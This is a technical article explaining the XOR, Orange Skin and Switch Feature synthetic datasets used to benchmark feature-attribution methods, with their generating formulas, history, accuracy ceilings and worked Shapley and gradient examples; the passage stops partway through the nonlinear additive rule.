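# XOR, Orange Skin and Switch Feature: synthetic datasets for testing feature-attribution methods

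## What these datasets are for and where they came from

XOR, Orange Skin and Switch Feature are small artificial datasets for testing feature-attribution methods, which are meant to identify the inputs a machine-learning model relied on to make a particular prediction. Chen, Song and colleagues introduced them in *Learning to Explain* (2018), along with a fourth, the nonlinear additive dataset, to test their own method. Each row contains random numbers and a label, 0 or 1, whose probability follows a known formula that depends on only a few of those numbers. Researchers therefore know which numbers matter and can mark a method's answer right or wrong.

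### Why real data have no answer key

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. The model takes inputs, called features, such as an applicant's income, debts, age and postcode, and outputs the probability that the applicant will repay. A rejected applicant will want to know why. One kind of answer is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for how much it mattered to this one prediction. Debts might get a high score, income a middling one and postcode one near zero. Some methods instead return a short list of the features that mattered. An explainer is any method that does either.

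The bank can check the model's predictions against its records of who repaid, but it has no records of which features the model used, so it can't check an explanation the same way. If two explainers disagree about the same applicant, the data can't show which is right. Choosing the explanation that looks more sensible doesn't settle it either, because a list with "postcode" at the top could come from a bad explainer or from a good explainer applied to a bad model.

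On real data, researchers therefore use proxies. Yoon (2020), in *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine*, acknowledges that nobody can count correct selections when the true relevance is unknown, and instead compares explainers on two medical datasets by how well a new model predicts deaths using the selected features. Similarly, Chen and colleagues kept ten words from each film review, fed only those to the model, and found that its prediction stayed the same for over 90% of the reviews.

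A method can score very well on these proxies even when its explanations are worthless. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) took the explainer that Chen and colleagues had built and trained it to pick one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. A second network, which saw only that pixel, then named the digit with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel is not enough to identify a digit. The explainer had itself classified the image and passed the result on through its choice of pixel, a failure that researchers now call information leakage. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) acknowledges a similar problem with its own results on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Without true explanations to compare against, a better score on these collections is not concrete evidence that a method has found the true explanation.

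Synthetic data avoid this problem because, as *Synthetic Data for Feature Selection* (2022) points out, the relevant features are known in advance.

### The test, step by step

1. Draw the features. For each data point the tester draws ten random numbers, X1 to X10, independently of one another. Nearly all of them come from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. (The feature that does the switching in Switch Feature comes from a distribution with two humps.)
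2. Compute the labels. The known formula, or generating rule, reads some of the features and turns them into a probability. A weighted coin flip with that probability then fixes the label. The features that the rule reads for a given data point are its true features, and the ones it never reads for any data point are noise features.
3. Train a model on the features and labels, without any hint about which features are the true ones. Chen and colleagues used a neural network with three hidden layers.
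4. Run the explainer on the trained model, one data point at a time, using fresh data. In the 2018 test this meant 10,000 points per dataset.
5. Compare the features that the explainer ranks highest, or selects, with the true features.

Step 2 uses log-odds. The odds of label 1 are P(Y=1)/P(Y=0), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so zero means an even chance. Log-odds are a convenient output for a formula built from sums of squares and sines because they can be any number, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. The logistic function, 1/(1+e^(−z)), converts log-odds z back to a probability, so log-odds of 2 give a probability of about 0.88 and log-odds of −2 give about 0.12.

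Some later papers write the probability of label 1 as 1/(1+e^U), which makes U the log-odds of label 0 rather than label 1. This swaps the two labels but does not change which features are the true ones.

Because a coin flip decides each label, even a model that has learned the rule perfectly will make mistakes. Among data points with log-odds of 2, for example, about one in eight gets the label 0. A tester therefore can't confirm that step 3 worked by waiting for 100% accuracy. Step 3 needs to work because the answer key describes the generating rule while the explainer describes the trained network, so the marking is fair only if the rule and the network use the same features.

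Some explainers skip step 3. Yoon notes that if the labels come from a dataset, the task is to find predictive features, and if they come from a model, the task is to explain that model. Several of the newer methods learn directly from the labels and make their own predictions, so there is no separate model to explain. Tables of results often list both kinds of method together.

### The explainers that recur

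The explainers that need the least computation use gradients. Gradient saliency measures how fast the model's output changes as one feature changes slightly, and uses the absolute value of that slope as the feature's score. Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's value. Chen and colleagues call it "Taylor" because it is the first-order term of a Taylor approximation of the model. DeepLIFT, a related method, compares the model's output with its output for a reference input and passes the difference back through the network, layer by layer, to the features.

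LIME and SHAP treat the model as a black box. LIME generates random points around the data point being explained, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients serve as the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which scores a feature by the average change in the prediction when that feature is added to the others, over all possible orders of adding features. The exact calculation usually takes too much computation, so Kernel SHAP, the version in the 2018 test, estimates it by sampling. Both methods are slow because they need thousands of runs of the model for each data point. They also divide the prediction into one share per feature, which is awkward when features affect the prediction only in combination.

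A third family of methods trains two networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector takes the whole data point as input and chooses some of its features, and the predictor predicts the label from those features alone. Training rewards selections that lead to accurate predictions. After training, explaining a new data point takes only one pass through the selector.

Chen and colleagues built the datasets to test L2X ("Learning to Explain"). L2X is trained to maximize the mutual information between the selected features and the model's response, that is, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The user has to fix the number of selected features in advance, and that number is the same for every data point. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) removed this restriction by penalizing each selected feature instead, so the number can vary. It also added a third network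 that takes all the features as input and serves as a baseline for judging the selections.

The two most recent methods address the leakage problem. REAL-X, from Jethani and colleagues, first trains the predictor on data with features hidden at random and only then trains the selector, so the two networks cannot develop a code between them during training. Hide&Seek (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) returns to training both networks together, but it blends each feature with a random draw from that feature's own distribution instead of blanking it out. A feature counts as less important when a prediction needs less of its original value.

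### Global and instance-wise selection

Choosing features is a much older problem than explaining predictions. Its classic form, global feature selection, finds one set of useful features for the whole dataset, usually to make a model smaller or more accurate. Instance-wise feature selection chooses features separately for each data point.

Ellinson and colleagues illustrate the difference with a café. On cold days its profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate, and on warm days on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. A global method has to put all the drinks on one list of features, while an instance-wise method can leave out hot chocolate on warm days. Temperature belongs on the list every day because it is a switch feature, meaning that it determines which of the other features matter.

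In XOR and Orange Skin, the label depends on the same features for every data point, so a good global method could score perfectly on both. In Switch Feature, the label depends on nine of the ten features across the whole dataset, but on only five for any one data point. If a global method lists all nine, then for each data point it includes four features that played no part in the label.

### From 2017 to 2026

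The recipes were first used to test global feature selection. The year before the L2X paper, its lead author, Jianbo Chen, worked on a feature-selection method based on kernels, a family of statistical tools for detecting nonlinear dependence. *Kernel Feature Selection via Conditional Covariance Minimization* (Chen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on three synthetic datasets with ten features each.

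One came from the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* and has two classes. In the first, all ten features follow the standard normal distribution. In the second, the first four features together give a point between 3 and 4 units from the origin, so the points form a shell around most of the first class. Another is a three-dimensional XOR problem, with clouds of points around the eight corners of a cube and each pair of opposite corners forming a class. No single feature carries information about the class, but the three together do. The last is a regression problem whose numeric target is the sum of four differently shaped functions of four features, plus noise.

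These datasets had only 10 to 100 points each. A method's score was the median rank it gave the true features, where lower is better.

For the L2X paper, Chen and colleagues adapted all three. They reduced XOR to two features and two classes. They turned the shell into Orange Skin, where the label's probability changes smoothly with distance from the origin in the first four dimensions. They also turned the regression problem into a classification problem, the nonlinear additive dataset. For the shell and XOR, they reversed the order in which the data are generated. The 2017 versions started with the class and generated the features from it, while the 2018 versions start with the features and use a formula to get the label's probability. This suits the new purpose better because a model also goes from features to label.

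The first three datasets could not show the advantage of an instance-wise method, so Chen and colleagues added Switch Feature. Its first feature determines whether the Orange Skin rule or the nonlinear additive rule produces the label, and each rule uses its own four features.

The 2019 INVASE paper reworked the earlier datasets into six, Syn1 to Syn6, which Yoon's dissertation describes in detail. Each has eleven features. Syn1 to Syn3 reuse the old rules but give each rule a separate set of features. Syn4 to Syn6 each combine two of those rules and use X11 to switch between them, applying one when X11 is below zero and the other when it isn't. Syn6 combines the same two rules as the original Switch Feature.

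| 2018 dataset | Syn counterpart | True features in 2018 | True features in the Syn version | Ability it is meant to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | Syn1 | X1, X2 | X1, X2 | Finding features that matter only together |
| Orange Skin | Syn2 | X1 to X4 | X3 to X6 | Finding several features with curved effects that add up |
| Nonlinear additive | Syn3 | X1 to X4 | X7 to X10 | The same, with a differently shaped effect for each feature |
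| Switch Feature | Syn6 | X1, plus X2 to X5 or X6 to X9 | X11, plus X3 to X6 or X7 to X10 | Changing the selection from point to point, and reporting the switch itself |
| None | Syn4 | – | X11, plus X1 and X2 or X3 to X6 | As for Syn6, with the number of true features also changing |
| None | Syn5 | – | X11, plus X1 and X2 or X7 to X10 | As for Syn4, with a different second rule |

In Syn4 and Syn5, a data point has either three or five true features. L2X selects the same number of features for every point, so it must get some of these points wrong however well it works. INVASE doesn't have this limitation, and Yoon writes that the extra datasets are there to highlight what INVASE can do. Each stage of this benchmark first appeared in a paper that also presented a new method, and Switch Feature and Syn4 to Syn6 favor methods that have the capability the new method added.

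Other researchers later reused the datasets. Jethani and colleagues used X11 to show that L2X and INVASE, the two methods the datasets were introduced with, tend to omit the switch feature. *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022) reuses the four 2018 datasets with the switch moved to the tenth feature, and *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) uses Orange Skin, the additive rule and Switch alongside real measurements of rice grains. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (2023) uses the six datasets from INVASE. A small Python package, *l2x-synthetic*, generates the 2018 datasets.

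In 2026, Ellinson and colleagues still opened their experiments with Syn1 to Syn6 in a paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They describe these as the same datasets that the earlier papers used. The design is the same, but some constants in the additive rule have changed, so scores on "Syn3" from two papers may be for slightly different problems.

Some recent work uses different recipes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) pairs 13 real datasets with nine synthetic designs from a new family, which has one setting for how strongly features interact and another for how strongly they correlate. In the 2018 datasets, the features are always independent, and each dataset's formula fixes the amount of interaction.

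## 2-dimensional XOR: two features that matter only together

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the logical operation that outputs true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. If true and false are equally likely for each input, knowing only one input doesn't help predict the output. The XOR dataset applies this to ordinary numbers, using plus and minus signs to represent true and false.

### The rule

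Each data point has ten independent standard normal features. The log-odds of label 1 are the product of the first two:

P(Y=1) = 1/(1+e^(−X1·X2))

If X1 and X2 have the same sign, their product is positive and label 1 is more likely. If the signs differ, label 0 is more likely. At X1 = X2 = 1 the probability of label 1 is 0.731, and at X1 = 1, X2 = −1 it is 0.269. X3 to X10 are noise features.

In the 2018 paper, Chen and colleagues wrote only that P(Y=1) is proportional to exp(X1·X2). This expression needs a divisor to become a probability, since it equals 2.72 at X1 = X2 = 1. The usual choice gives label 0 a weight of 1, which makes the divisor 1+exp(X1·X2) and produces the formula above. Giving label 0 a weight of exp(−X1·X2) instead would produce log-odds of 2·X1·X2 and a noticeably easier dataset.

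Ellinson and colleagues swap the labels in this rule, so label 1 is more likely when the signs differ, which is closer to the literal meaning of XOR. The two versions are equally hard because replacing X1 with −X1 turns one into the other, and a standard normal feature has the same distribution when its sign is flipped.

### The 3-dimensional version

To generate each point in the 2017 cube problem, Chen and colleagues picked one of the four classes, then one of its two opposite corners, and added normal noise with variance 0.5 to each coordinate.

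The cube problem is built out of pairwise interactions, and the 2018 version keeps one of them, so going from three features to two matters less than one might expect. In the cube problem, two of the three features are enough to narrow down the class. For example, if X1 and X2 have the same sign, two of the four classes become more likely than the other two. A second pair of features then separates the two more likely classes.

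The cube version is also much less noisy. The best strategy is to read the three signs and pick the matching pair of corners, which gives the right class about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best possible accuracy on the 2018 version is lower, even though it has only two classes.

### Why each feature alone is uninformative

When only X1 is known, P(Y=1) stays at exactly one half, whatever the value of X1. The proof takes three steps, in which σ denotes the logistic function.

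1. Fix X1 at some number a. The probability of label 1 is now the average of σ(a·X2) over all the values X2 might take.
2. The logistic function satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so the probabilities at X2 = b and X2 = −b add up to 1 and their average is one half.
3. X2 is exactly as likely to be near b as near −b. Every value has such a partner, so the whole average is one half.

The same argument works for X2. Adding noise features changes nothing, so X1 together with X3 to X10 is still useless. Only sets containing both X1 and X2 carry information about the label.

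Recent papers give a shorter argument. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* notes that if one of two independent, mean-zero features is fixed, the other still averages zero, so their product does too. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) uses this to argue that no single feature is informative in its own dataset of six product pairs. The argument is not quite enough for labels drawn from a logistic rule. The logistic curve isn't a straight line, so an average log-odds of zero doesn't guarantee an average probability of one half. If X2 were 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, its mean would be zero, but label 1 would have probability 0.47 at X1 = 1 and 0.53 at X1 = −1. The normal distribution avoids this problem because it is symmetric.

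Any method that compares features with the label one at a time, averaging over the rest, must therefore fail. Ranking features by their correlation or individual mutual information with the label puts all ten in an essentially random order. Greedy methods have the same problem at their first step. A decision tree, for instance, starts by looking for the single cut that best separates the labels, but here every cut on every feature leaves both sides at 50:50 apart from chance.

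The proof does not apply to methods that change one feature while holding the others at their actual values. If X2 is 2, changing X1 from −1 to 1 raises the probability of label 1 from 0.12 to 0.88. Gradients and permutation tests work this way, so they can detect XOR even though they also handle one feature at a time.

Considering features jointly doesn't guarantee success either. On the cube problem, the 2017 kernel method found the true features from fewer than 50 data points. BAHSIC, a related kernel method that starts with all the features and eliminates them step by step, hadn't converged at 100 points.

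### Why the best possible accuracy is 63%

The best prediction for any data point is label 1 if X1·X2 is positive and label 0 if it is negative. This is right with probability σ(|X1·X2|). Averaging that over the two normal distributions by numerical integration gives 63.2%, so a model that has learned the rule perfectly is wrong on more than a third of the data. (With log-odds of 2·X1·X2, the alternative reading of the 2018 formula, the ceiling would be about 71%.)

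The ceiling is so low because the product of two standard normal numbers is usually small, as one factor near zero is enough to make it so. The rule also doesn't scale the product up, for example by multiplying it by 10. For half of all data points, the product lies between about −0.37 and 0.37, where the more likely label has a probability of at most 0.59. Only about one point in twenty has a label that is more than 90% predictable. Accuracy is therefore a weak check on whether a network has learned this rule.

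### Shapley values and gradients

For a model that has learned the rule exactly, the correct output of several explainers can be worked out by hand.

Shapley values depend on the model's average prediction when some features keep their actual values and the others vary at random. The proof above shows that this average is 0.5 unless both X1 and X2 are fixed, in which case it is p, the actual prediction. As features are fixed one at a time, the first of these two therefore changes nothing, and the second moves the average from 0.5 to p. Each comes second in half of all orders, so each gets (p − 0.5)/2. At X1 = X2 = 1, that is (0.731 − 0.5)/2, or about 0.116. The noise features get exactly zero.

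By contrast, the gradient for each feature depends on the other feature's value. The slope of the prediction p is p(1−p)·X2 with respect to X1 and p(1−p)·X1 with respect to X2.

| X1, X2 | P(Y=1) | Shapley value of each true feature | Slope for X1 | Slope for X2 | Slope times value, each true feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.731 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 1, −1 | 0.269 | −0.116 | −0.197 | 0.197 | −0.197 |
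| 2, 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.495 | 0.050 |
| 2, 2 | 0.982 | 0.241 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.071 |

At (2, 0.1), gradient saliency gives X2 a score twenty times that of X1, although the rule needs both. In a perfect model, X1 would still rank second, because the noise features have slopes of zero. But a trained network is never perfect, and X1's slope of 0.025 could easily be smaller than the accidental slopes of the noise features. In about 15% of data points, at least one of the two true features is within 0.1 of zero. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value makes the two scores equal, but both are then small.

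The last row shows another weakness. The model is far more certain at (2, 2) than at (1, 1), but the slopes are smaller because the logistic curve flattens near 0 and 1.

The signs of the Shapley values can also distort the ranking. When X1 and X2 have opposite signs, which happens half the time, both have negative Shapley values for label 1, so ranking features from highest to lowest would put these two true features below all eight noise features. Ranking by absolute value, or explaining whichever label is more likely, fixes this.

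Many implementations of Shapley values save computation by replacing absent features with one fixed reference input instead of averaging over random draws. On this dataset, a reference of all zeros happens to give the same answer, because a zero factor makes the product zero and the prediction 0.5. But a fixed reference can fail with true/false inputs. If both inputs to a logical XOR are true and the reference is all false, switching on one input changes the output from false to true, and switching on the other changes it back. Each input contributes +1 when switched on first and −1 when switched on second, so both get a Shapley value of zero, the same as a noise feature.

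LIME's scores depend on how widely it spreads its random points. In a very small neighborhood, its coefficients approach the slopes in the table. A linear fit over the whole dataset would give every feature a coefficient of zero.

In the 2018 test, DeepLIFT, SHAP and L2X did best on XOR.

### Studies of logical rules

Other researchers have tested explainers on true/false versions of XOR. These have no label noise, and the data can include every possible input, so it's much easier to confirm that a network has learned the task.

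Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, trained networks with 12 true/false inputs to 100% accuracy on logical formulas. They then ran explainers, including their own method, B-ReX, on all 4,096 possible inputs and counted how often the top-ranked features exactly matched the relevant ones.

| Explainer | AND | OR | XOR |
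|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepLIFT | 96% | 81% | 83% |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 88% | 88% | 69% |
| Gradient saliency | 84% | 74% | 68% |
| Gradient times input | 14% | 64% | 20% |
| Kernel SHAP | 7% | 5% | 2% |

Sampled Shapley values score 19 percentage points lower on XOR than on AND, and gradient saliency scores 16 points lower. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues attribute the Shapley result to the estimates being sensitive to sampling, because a "true" input can push an XOR either way depending on the other input. The problem with gradients is that a logical formula has no slope, so they depend on how the network happened to fill in the space between the true/false points.

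The Kernel SHAP figure shouldn't count as evidence about XOR. The method did almost as badly on AND, which is much easier for it, and it was among the best on XOR in 2018. The study used a software library's default settings, and the poor result seems more likely to have come from using too few samples per explanation.

A second experiment used random formulas with 3 to 10 variables and compared the full set of scores with a ground truth, the degree of responsibility. An input's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before changing that input alters the output. Allowing XOR and NOT as well as AND and OR made most explainers worse. For formulas with ten variables, the distance from the ground truth (where zero is a perfect match) rose from 0.175 to 0.269 for Shapley values and from 0.072 to 0.109 for DeepLIFT. Gradient saliency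 improved slightly at every formula size, with its distance falling from 0.146 to 0.122 for ten variables. B-ReX scored best throughout, but it was designed to estimate the measure used as the ground truth.

Two larger studies added inputs that the formula does not use, equivalent to noise features, and checked whether explainers ranked the needed inputs above them. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, tested 12 methods on nine datasets that combined AND, OR and XOR gates. Datasets whose final gate was XOR were the hardest. Schwenke and Atzmueller also hid the low-scoring inputs and trained new networks on the rest. These networks were more accurate than the visible inputs alone allowed, so the pattern of hidden inputs must also have carried information about the label.

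The follow-up, *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025), covered 14 methods, 21 datasets and 404,880 trained networks, including retrained ones. The main results use only cases where the original network reached 100% accuracy on held-out data. Even so, every method often ranked at least one needed feature no higher than an irrelevant one. Averaged over the datasets, with the two classes weighted equally, this happened for 26% of inputs with integrated gradients, the best method on this measure, and 53% with the worst method.

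All the methods struggled with XOR, but some did better than others. On datasets with only XOR gates, feature permutation had the best average rank across the study's measures, at 3.5 out of 14, while Kernel SHAP averaged 8.8. On datasets mixing AND and OR, Kernel SHAP ranked better, averaging 3.9 to feature permutation's 7.8. Feature permutation shuffles one feature's values between data points and measures how much the predictions change. This suits a two-input XOR because changing either input always flips the output.

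The results for decision trees are more confusing. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) generated 12 two-feature XOR datasets of 1,000 points each, with varying correlation and label noise. They argue that each feature should ideally have an importance of 0.5. Five of the six explainers gave X1 more importance than X2, and SHAP methods were the least consistent with the ideal values.

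The explainers may not have been at fault. The study lists feature means of 0 and 1, so the data were not centred on zero. Suppose X1 has mean 0, X2 has mean 1 and the XOR compares their signs. X2 is then positive 84% of the time, so X1 alone predicts the label with 84% accuracy. For a typical point with both features positive, exact Shapley values would give X1 about five times the importance of X2. The trees' performance also suggests that the dataset was lopsided. Without label noise, trees limited to two levels of cuts reached 100% accuracy. A greedy tree would be unlikely to manage this on a balanced XOR, because it would have no signal for where to make the first cut.

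In the noisiest datasets, half the labels were flipped at random, which left nothing to learn. One tree scored 52% on such data, yet its built-in importance measure still assigned 0.83 to X1 and 0.17 to X2. Importance scores can therefore differ widely between features even when neither helps predict the label.

### Interactions that XOR leaves out

XOR tests whether an explainer can detect one interaction between two independent features. With ten features there are only 45 possible pairs, so a method could pass by checking every pair. The same method would fail if the log-odds were X1·X2·X3, because then even a pair of true features carries no information about the label. Success on XOR is also a poor guide to success on other logical rules. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that for any number of features there are true/false functions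 on which Shapley values give misleading information about relative importance. Shapley values are not misleading in this way on XOR with random, balanced inputs, because the true features get equal shares and the noise features get zero.

Correlation between X1 and X2 would also make each true feature informative about the label on its own. If the correlation were 0.5, X1 = 2 would make a positive X2 likely, and the probability of label 1 given only X1 = 2 would be about 0.79. A method that ignores interactions could then find both features.

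The 2018 dataset also doesn't test whether an explainer reveals that the features interact, because its answer key is just the list X1, X2. At X1 = X2 = 1, a model that predicts 0.5 + 0.116·X1 + 0.116·X2 has the same output and the same Shapley values as the XOR rule, although its features don't interact. Telling the two models apart requires a score for the pair, which is the effect of fixing both features minus the effects of fixing each one alone. This score is 0.231 − 0 − 0 = 0.231 for XOR and 0.231 − 0.116 − 0.116, or zero up to rounding, for the additive model. Schwenke and Atzmueller argue for scores of this kind and conclude that a simple explanation of an XOR with n inputs needs scores for groups of n inputs.

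## Orange Skin and the nonlinear additive rule: four features whose effects add up

Orange Skin and the nonlinear additive dataset each have four true features. Each feature has its own effect on the log-odds, and the four effects add up. In XOR, by contrast, each true feature is useless without the other.

### The Orange Skin rule

Each data point again has ten independent standard normal features, and the log-odds of label 1 are

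X1² + X2² + X3² + X4² − 4

X5 to X10 are noise features. The sum of the four squares is the squared distance from the origin in the first four dimensions, so the log-odds are zero on a sphere of radius 2. Label 0 is more likely inside the sphere, and label 1 is more likely outside it. The probability of label 1 is 0.018 at the centre and rises smoothly towards 1 with distance.

The name comes from the picture of one class wrapped around the other like the peel of an orange. Chen and colleagues describe the points with label 1 as centred around a sphere. The rule itself has no outer edge, since the log-odds keep rising with distance. The peel has a limited thickness because normally distributed points become rare far from the origin. By numerical integration, about 80% of the points with label 1 lie between 1.7 and 3.1 units from the centre. (In papers that swap the labels, such as *Parameter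 Averaging for Feature Ranking*, label 0 is the peel.)

About 40.6% of points fall outside the sphere. The sum of four squared standard normal variables follows the chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, so it exceeds s with probability e^(−s/2)·(1 + s/2), which equals 3e^(−2) at s = 4. About 44% of points get label 1, because the coin flips give label 1 to more points inside the sphere than they give label 0 to points outside it.

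Subtracting 4 keeps the classes roughly balanced, because each square averages 1 and the four together average 4. A different number of squares would need a different constant. With three squares and the same constant, only 26% of points would have positive log-odds, and with five squares 55% would. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* gives the three-square version for Syn2, which is probably a misprint, since the same paper's switching datasets have the usual four. *ProtoGate* (2023), which adapts the INVASE datasets to test a feature-selection network for biomedical data, uses the five-square version in one of its rules and describes its datasets as imbalanced.

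Orange Skin's labels are much less noisy than XOR's. A model that has learned the exact rule predicts 82% of the labels correctly, compared with 63% for XOR, so accuracy is a more useful check on training here.

It's also easier for methods that look at one feature at a time. With nothing else known, the probability of label 1 is 0.32 when X1 = 0 and 0.86 when X1 is either 2 or −2. Because large positive and negative values favor label 1 equally, the correlation between each feature and the label is zero, and a method that fits straight lines detects no effect.

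Published scores are consistent with this. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* reprints results from the INVASE paper in which LASSO, a linear method that drops features with weak coefficients, found 39.8% of the true features in Syn2, close to the 36% expected from picking four of the eleven features at random. A decision tree, which can separate the middle of a feature's range from its two ends, found all the true features.

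### The textbook version

The 2017 shell problem from Chen and colleagues has sharper boundaries. One class lies entirely between 3 and 4 units from the centre, and only 5.8% of the other class falls inside that shell. With equal numbers in each class, a classifier that labels points by whether they lie in the shell is right 97% of the time.

The textbook version, written as a formula from features to label, is a step function. The probability of the shell class is 0.945 between 3 and 4 units from the centre and zero everywhere else, so points beyond the outer edge belong to the same class as points in the middle.

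A step like this would be a poor test for many explainers. Its slope is zero at almost every point, so gradient methods applied to the exact rule would have no nonzero slope to measure. The smooth 2018 rule has a nonzero slope nearly everywhere, so it loses some accuracy but is a fairer test of gradient methods.

The 2018 rule also makes the four features' effects additive. Raising X1 from 0 to 2 always adds 4 to the log-odds. In the shell problem, the same change can move a point into the shell, within it or out of the far side, depending on the other three features.

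The same change in a feature doesn't always change the probability by the same amount. If the other three squares are all zero, raising X1 from 0 to 2 raises the probability of label 1 from 0.018 to 0.5. If they add up to 5, it raises the probability only from 0.73 to 0.99. For an explainer that works with probabilities, the features therefore interact to some extent, although they don't interact in the log-odds.

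### One point with several correct explanations

At the point where X1 = 2, X2 = 1, X3 = 0.1 and X4 = 0, the squares add up to 5.01, the log-odds are 1.01, and the probability of label 1 is 0.73.

Shapley values are easy to work out on the log-odds scale. Because the effects add up and the features are independent, the order in which features become known makes no difference, and each feature's Shapley value is its own term minus that term's average. Here the term is X² and its average is 1, so the Shapley value is X² − 1. The slope of X² is 2X, so the gradient for each true feature is twice that feature's value.

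| Explanation of the log-odds | X1 = 2 | X2 = 1 | X3 = 0.1 | X4 = 0 | Each noise feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3 | 0 | −0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley value, reference input of all zeros | 4 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times value | 8 | 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME with four bins per feature | 1.14 | 1.14 | −1.14 | −1.14 | 0 |

All of these rows are correct, but Shapley values give X2 the same score as a noise feature, and gradients do the same for X4. The answer key lists X1 to X4 for every point, so scoring against it marks Shapley values as missing X2 and gradients as missing X4.

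The two zeros have different causes. X4 has a gradient of zero because it is at the bottom of its curve, where a tiny change in either direction makes no difference, although setting X4 to 2 would add 4 to the log-odds. X2 has a Shapley value of zero because its square is exactly average, so learning that X2 = 1 leaves the expected log-odds unchanged. Moving X2 even slightly would change the log-odds.

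For XOR, replacing absent features with zeros gave the same Shapley values as averaging over random draws. Here, the choice of reference changes which true feature gets a value of zero. Setting X4 = 0 lowers the log-odds by 1 compared with an average point but has no effect compared with a point at the origin.

As with XOR, the small accidental scores that noise features get in a trained network can outrank a true feature whose correct score is near zero. This happens often enough to affect results, since at least one of the four true features has a Shapley value within 0.1 of zero in about 18% of data points, and a gradient that close to zero in 15%.

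Every true feature with a value between −1 and 1 has a negative Shapley value for label 1. Ranking by signed scores would therefore put 68% of the true features below the noise features, compared with half in XOR.

LIME avoids the problem because it treats each feature coarsely. By default, its standard software sorts a feature's values into four bins with equal numbers of data points, then measures how the prediction changes when the feature is in its current bin instead of another. For a standard normal feature, the bin edges are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. The feature's square averages 0.14 in the two inner bins and 1.86 in the two outer ones, so being in an inner bin lowers the log-odds by an average of 1.14, and being in an outer bin raises them by the same amount. Every true feature therefore gets a score of the same size at every point, well away from zero.

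In the 2018 test, all the explainers scored close to the best possible on Orange Skin, and Chen and colleagues found L2X and LIME the most stable across data points. If they ran LIME with its default bins, the arithmetic above would explain its stability. LIME would then have done well because it treats X2 = 1 and X2 = 3 as the same.

The metric determines whether a near-zero score for one true feature makes an explanation's result worse. The 2018 test used the median rank of the true features. If three of the four take the first three places, the median is 2.5, the best possible result, regardless of where the fourth ranks. Later papers count how many true features are in the selection, so an explanation that misses the fourth loses a quarter of the marks for that data point.

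*Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* reprints results in which LIME finds 100% of the true features in Syn2 and SHAP finds 93.3% on that stricter count. Correct near-zero values could account for the whole gap, because 6.7% of true features have an exact Shapley value within 0.14 of zero. Sampling error in Kernel SHAP could also produce a gap this large, and the published score isn't enough to distinguish the two causes.

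### Relevance and contribution

The disagreement over X2 and X4 arises because "this feature mattered" can mean two things. A feature is relevant if the rule uses it, so some change to it would change the probability of the label. It contributes to a prediction if its actual value moves that prediction up or down compared with some starting point. The answer key records relevance, Shapley values measure contribution, and gradients measure the effect of very small changes.

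The bank example from the introduction shows why someone might want either. Suppose the bank's model uses income, and an applicant's income is exactly average. If a regulator asks which inputs the model uses, the answer should include income. But if the applicant asks why the bank refused the loan, the answer should probably be that income neither helped nor hurt. An explainer that leaves income out would therefore fail a test written for the regulator, even though its output is correct for the applicant.

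The answer key is arguably still right for methods that select features, because their stated goal is closer to relevance. Ellinson and colleagues define the important features of a data point as the smallest set that gives the same label probability as all the features together. L2X looks for the features that are most informative about the model's response. X2 is informative in general, whatever its value, because knowing it removes a quarter of the variance in the log-odds.

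But the match is imperfect even for these methods. When a predictor is given every feature of the worked point except one, the correct probability is an average over the values the hidden feature might have had.

| Hidden feature | Probability of label 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| X1 | 0.16 |
| X2 | 0.67 |
| X3 | 0.83 |
| X4 | 0.84 |
| Any noise feature | 0.73 |

Hiding X2 makes the smallest difference of the four features. If X2 were about 0.83 instead of 1, hiding it would make no difference, and the smallest sufficient set would leave it out. With continuous features, such an exact value has probability zero, so under the strict definition the set is X1 to X4 for practically every data point. Cases where hiding a feature makes almost no difference are common, though. INVASE and similar methods penalize each selected feature, so their training objective favors dropping a feature wherever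 the loss in accuracy is smaller than the penalty. A selector can therefore leave out X2 here and still be optimizing its objective correctly.

Orange Skin is still useful, because an explainer that regularly ranks X7 above X1 when X1 = 2 is wrong under either definition of importance, and most data points have no true feature with a score near zero. But a small difference between two good explainers, such as 95% against 100%, may reflect different definitions of importance rather than a difference in how faithfully they describe the model.

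### The nonlinear additive rule

In Orange Skin, a true feature contributes little only at particular points. In the nonlinear additive dataset, as Chen and colleagues printed the rule, three of the four true features contribute little at almost every point. The log-odds are

−100·sin(2·X1) + 2·|X2| + X3 + e^(−X4)

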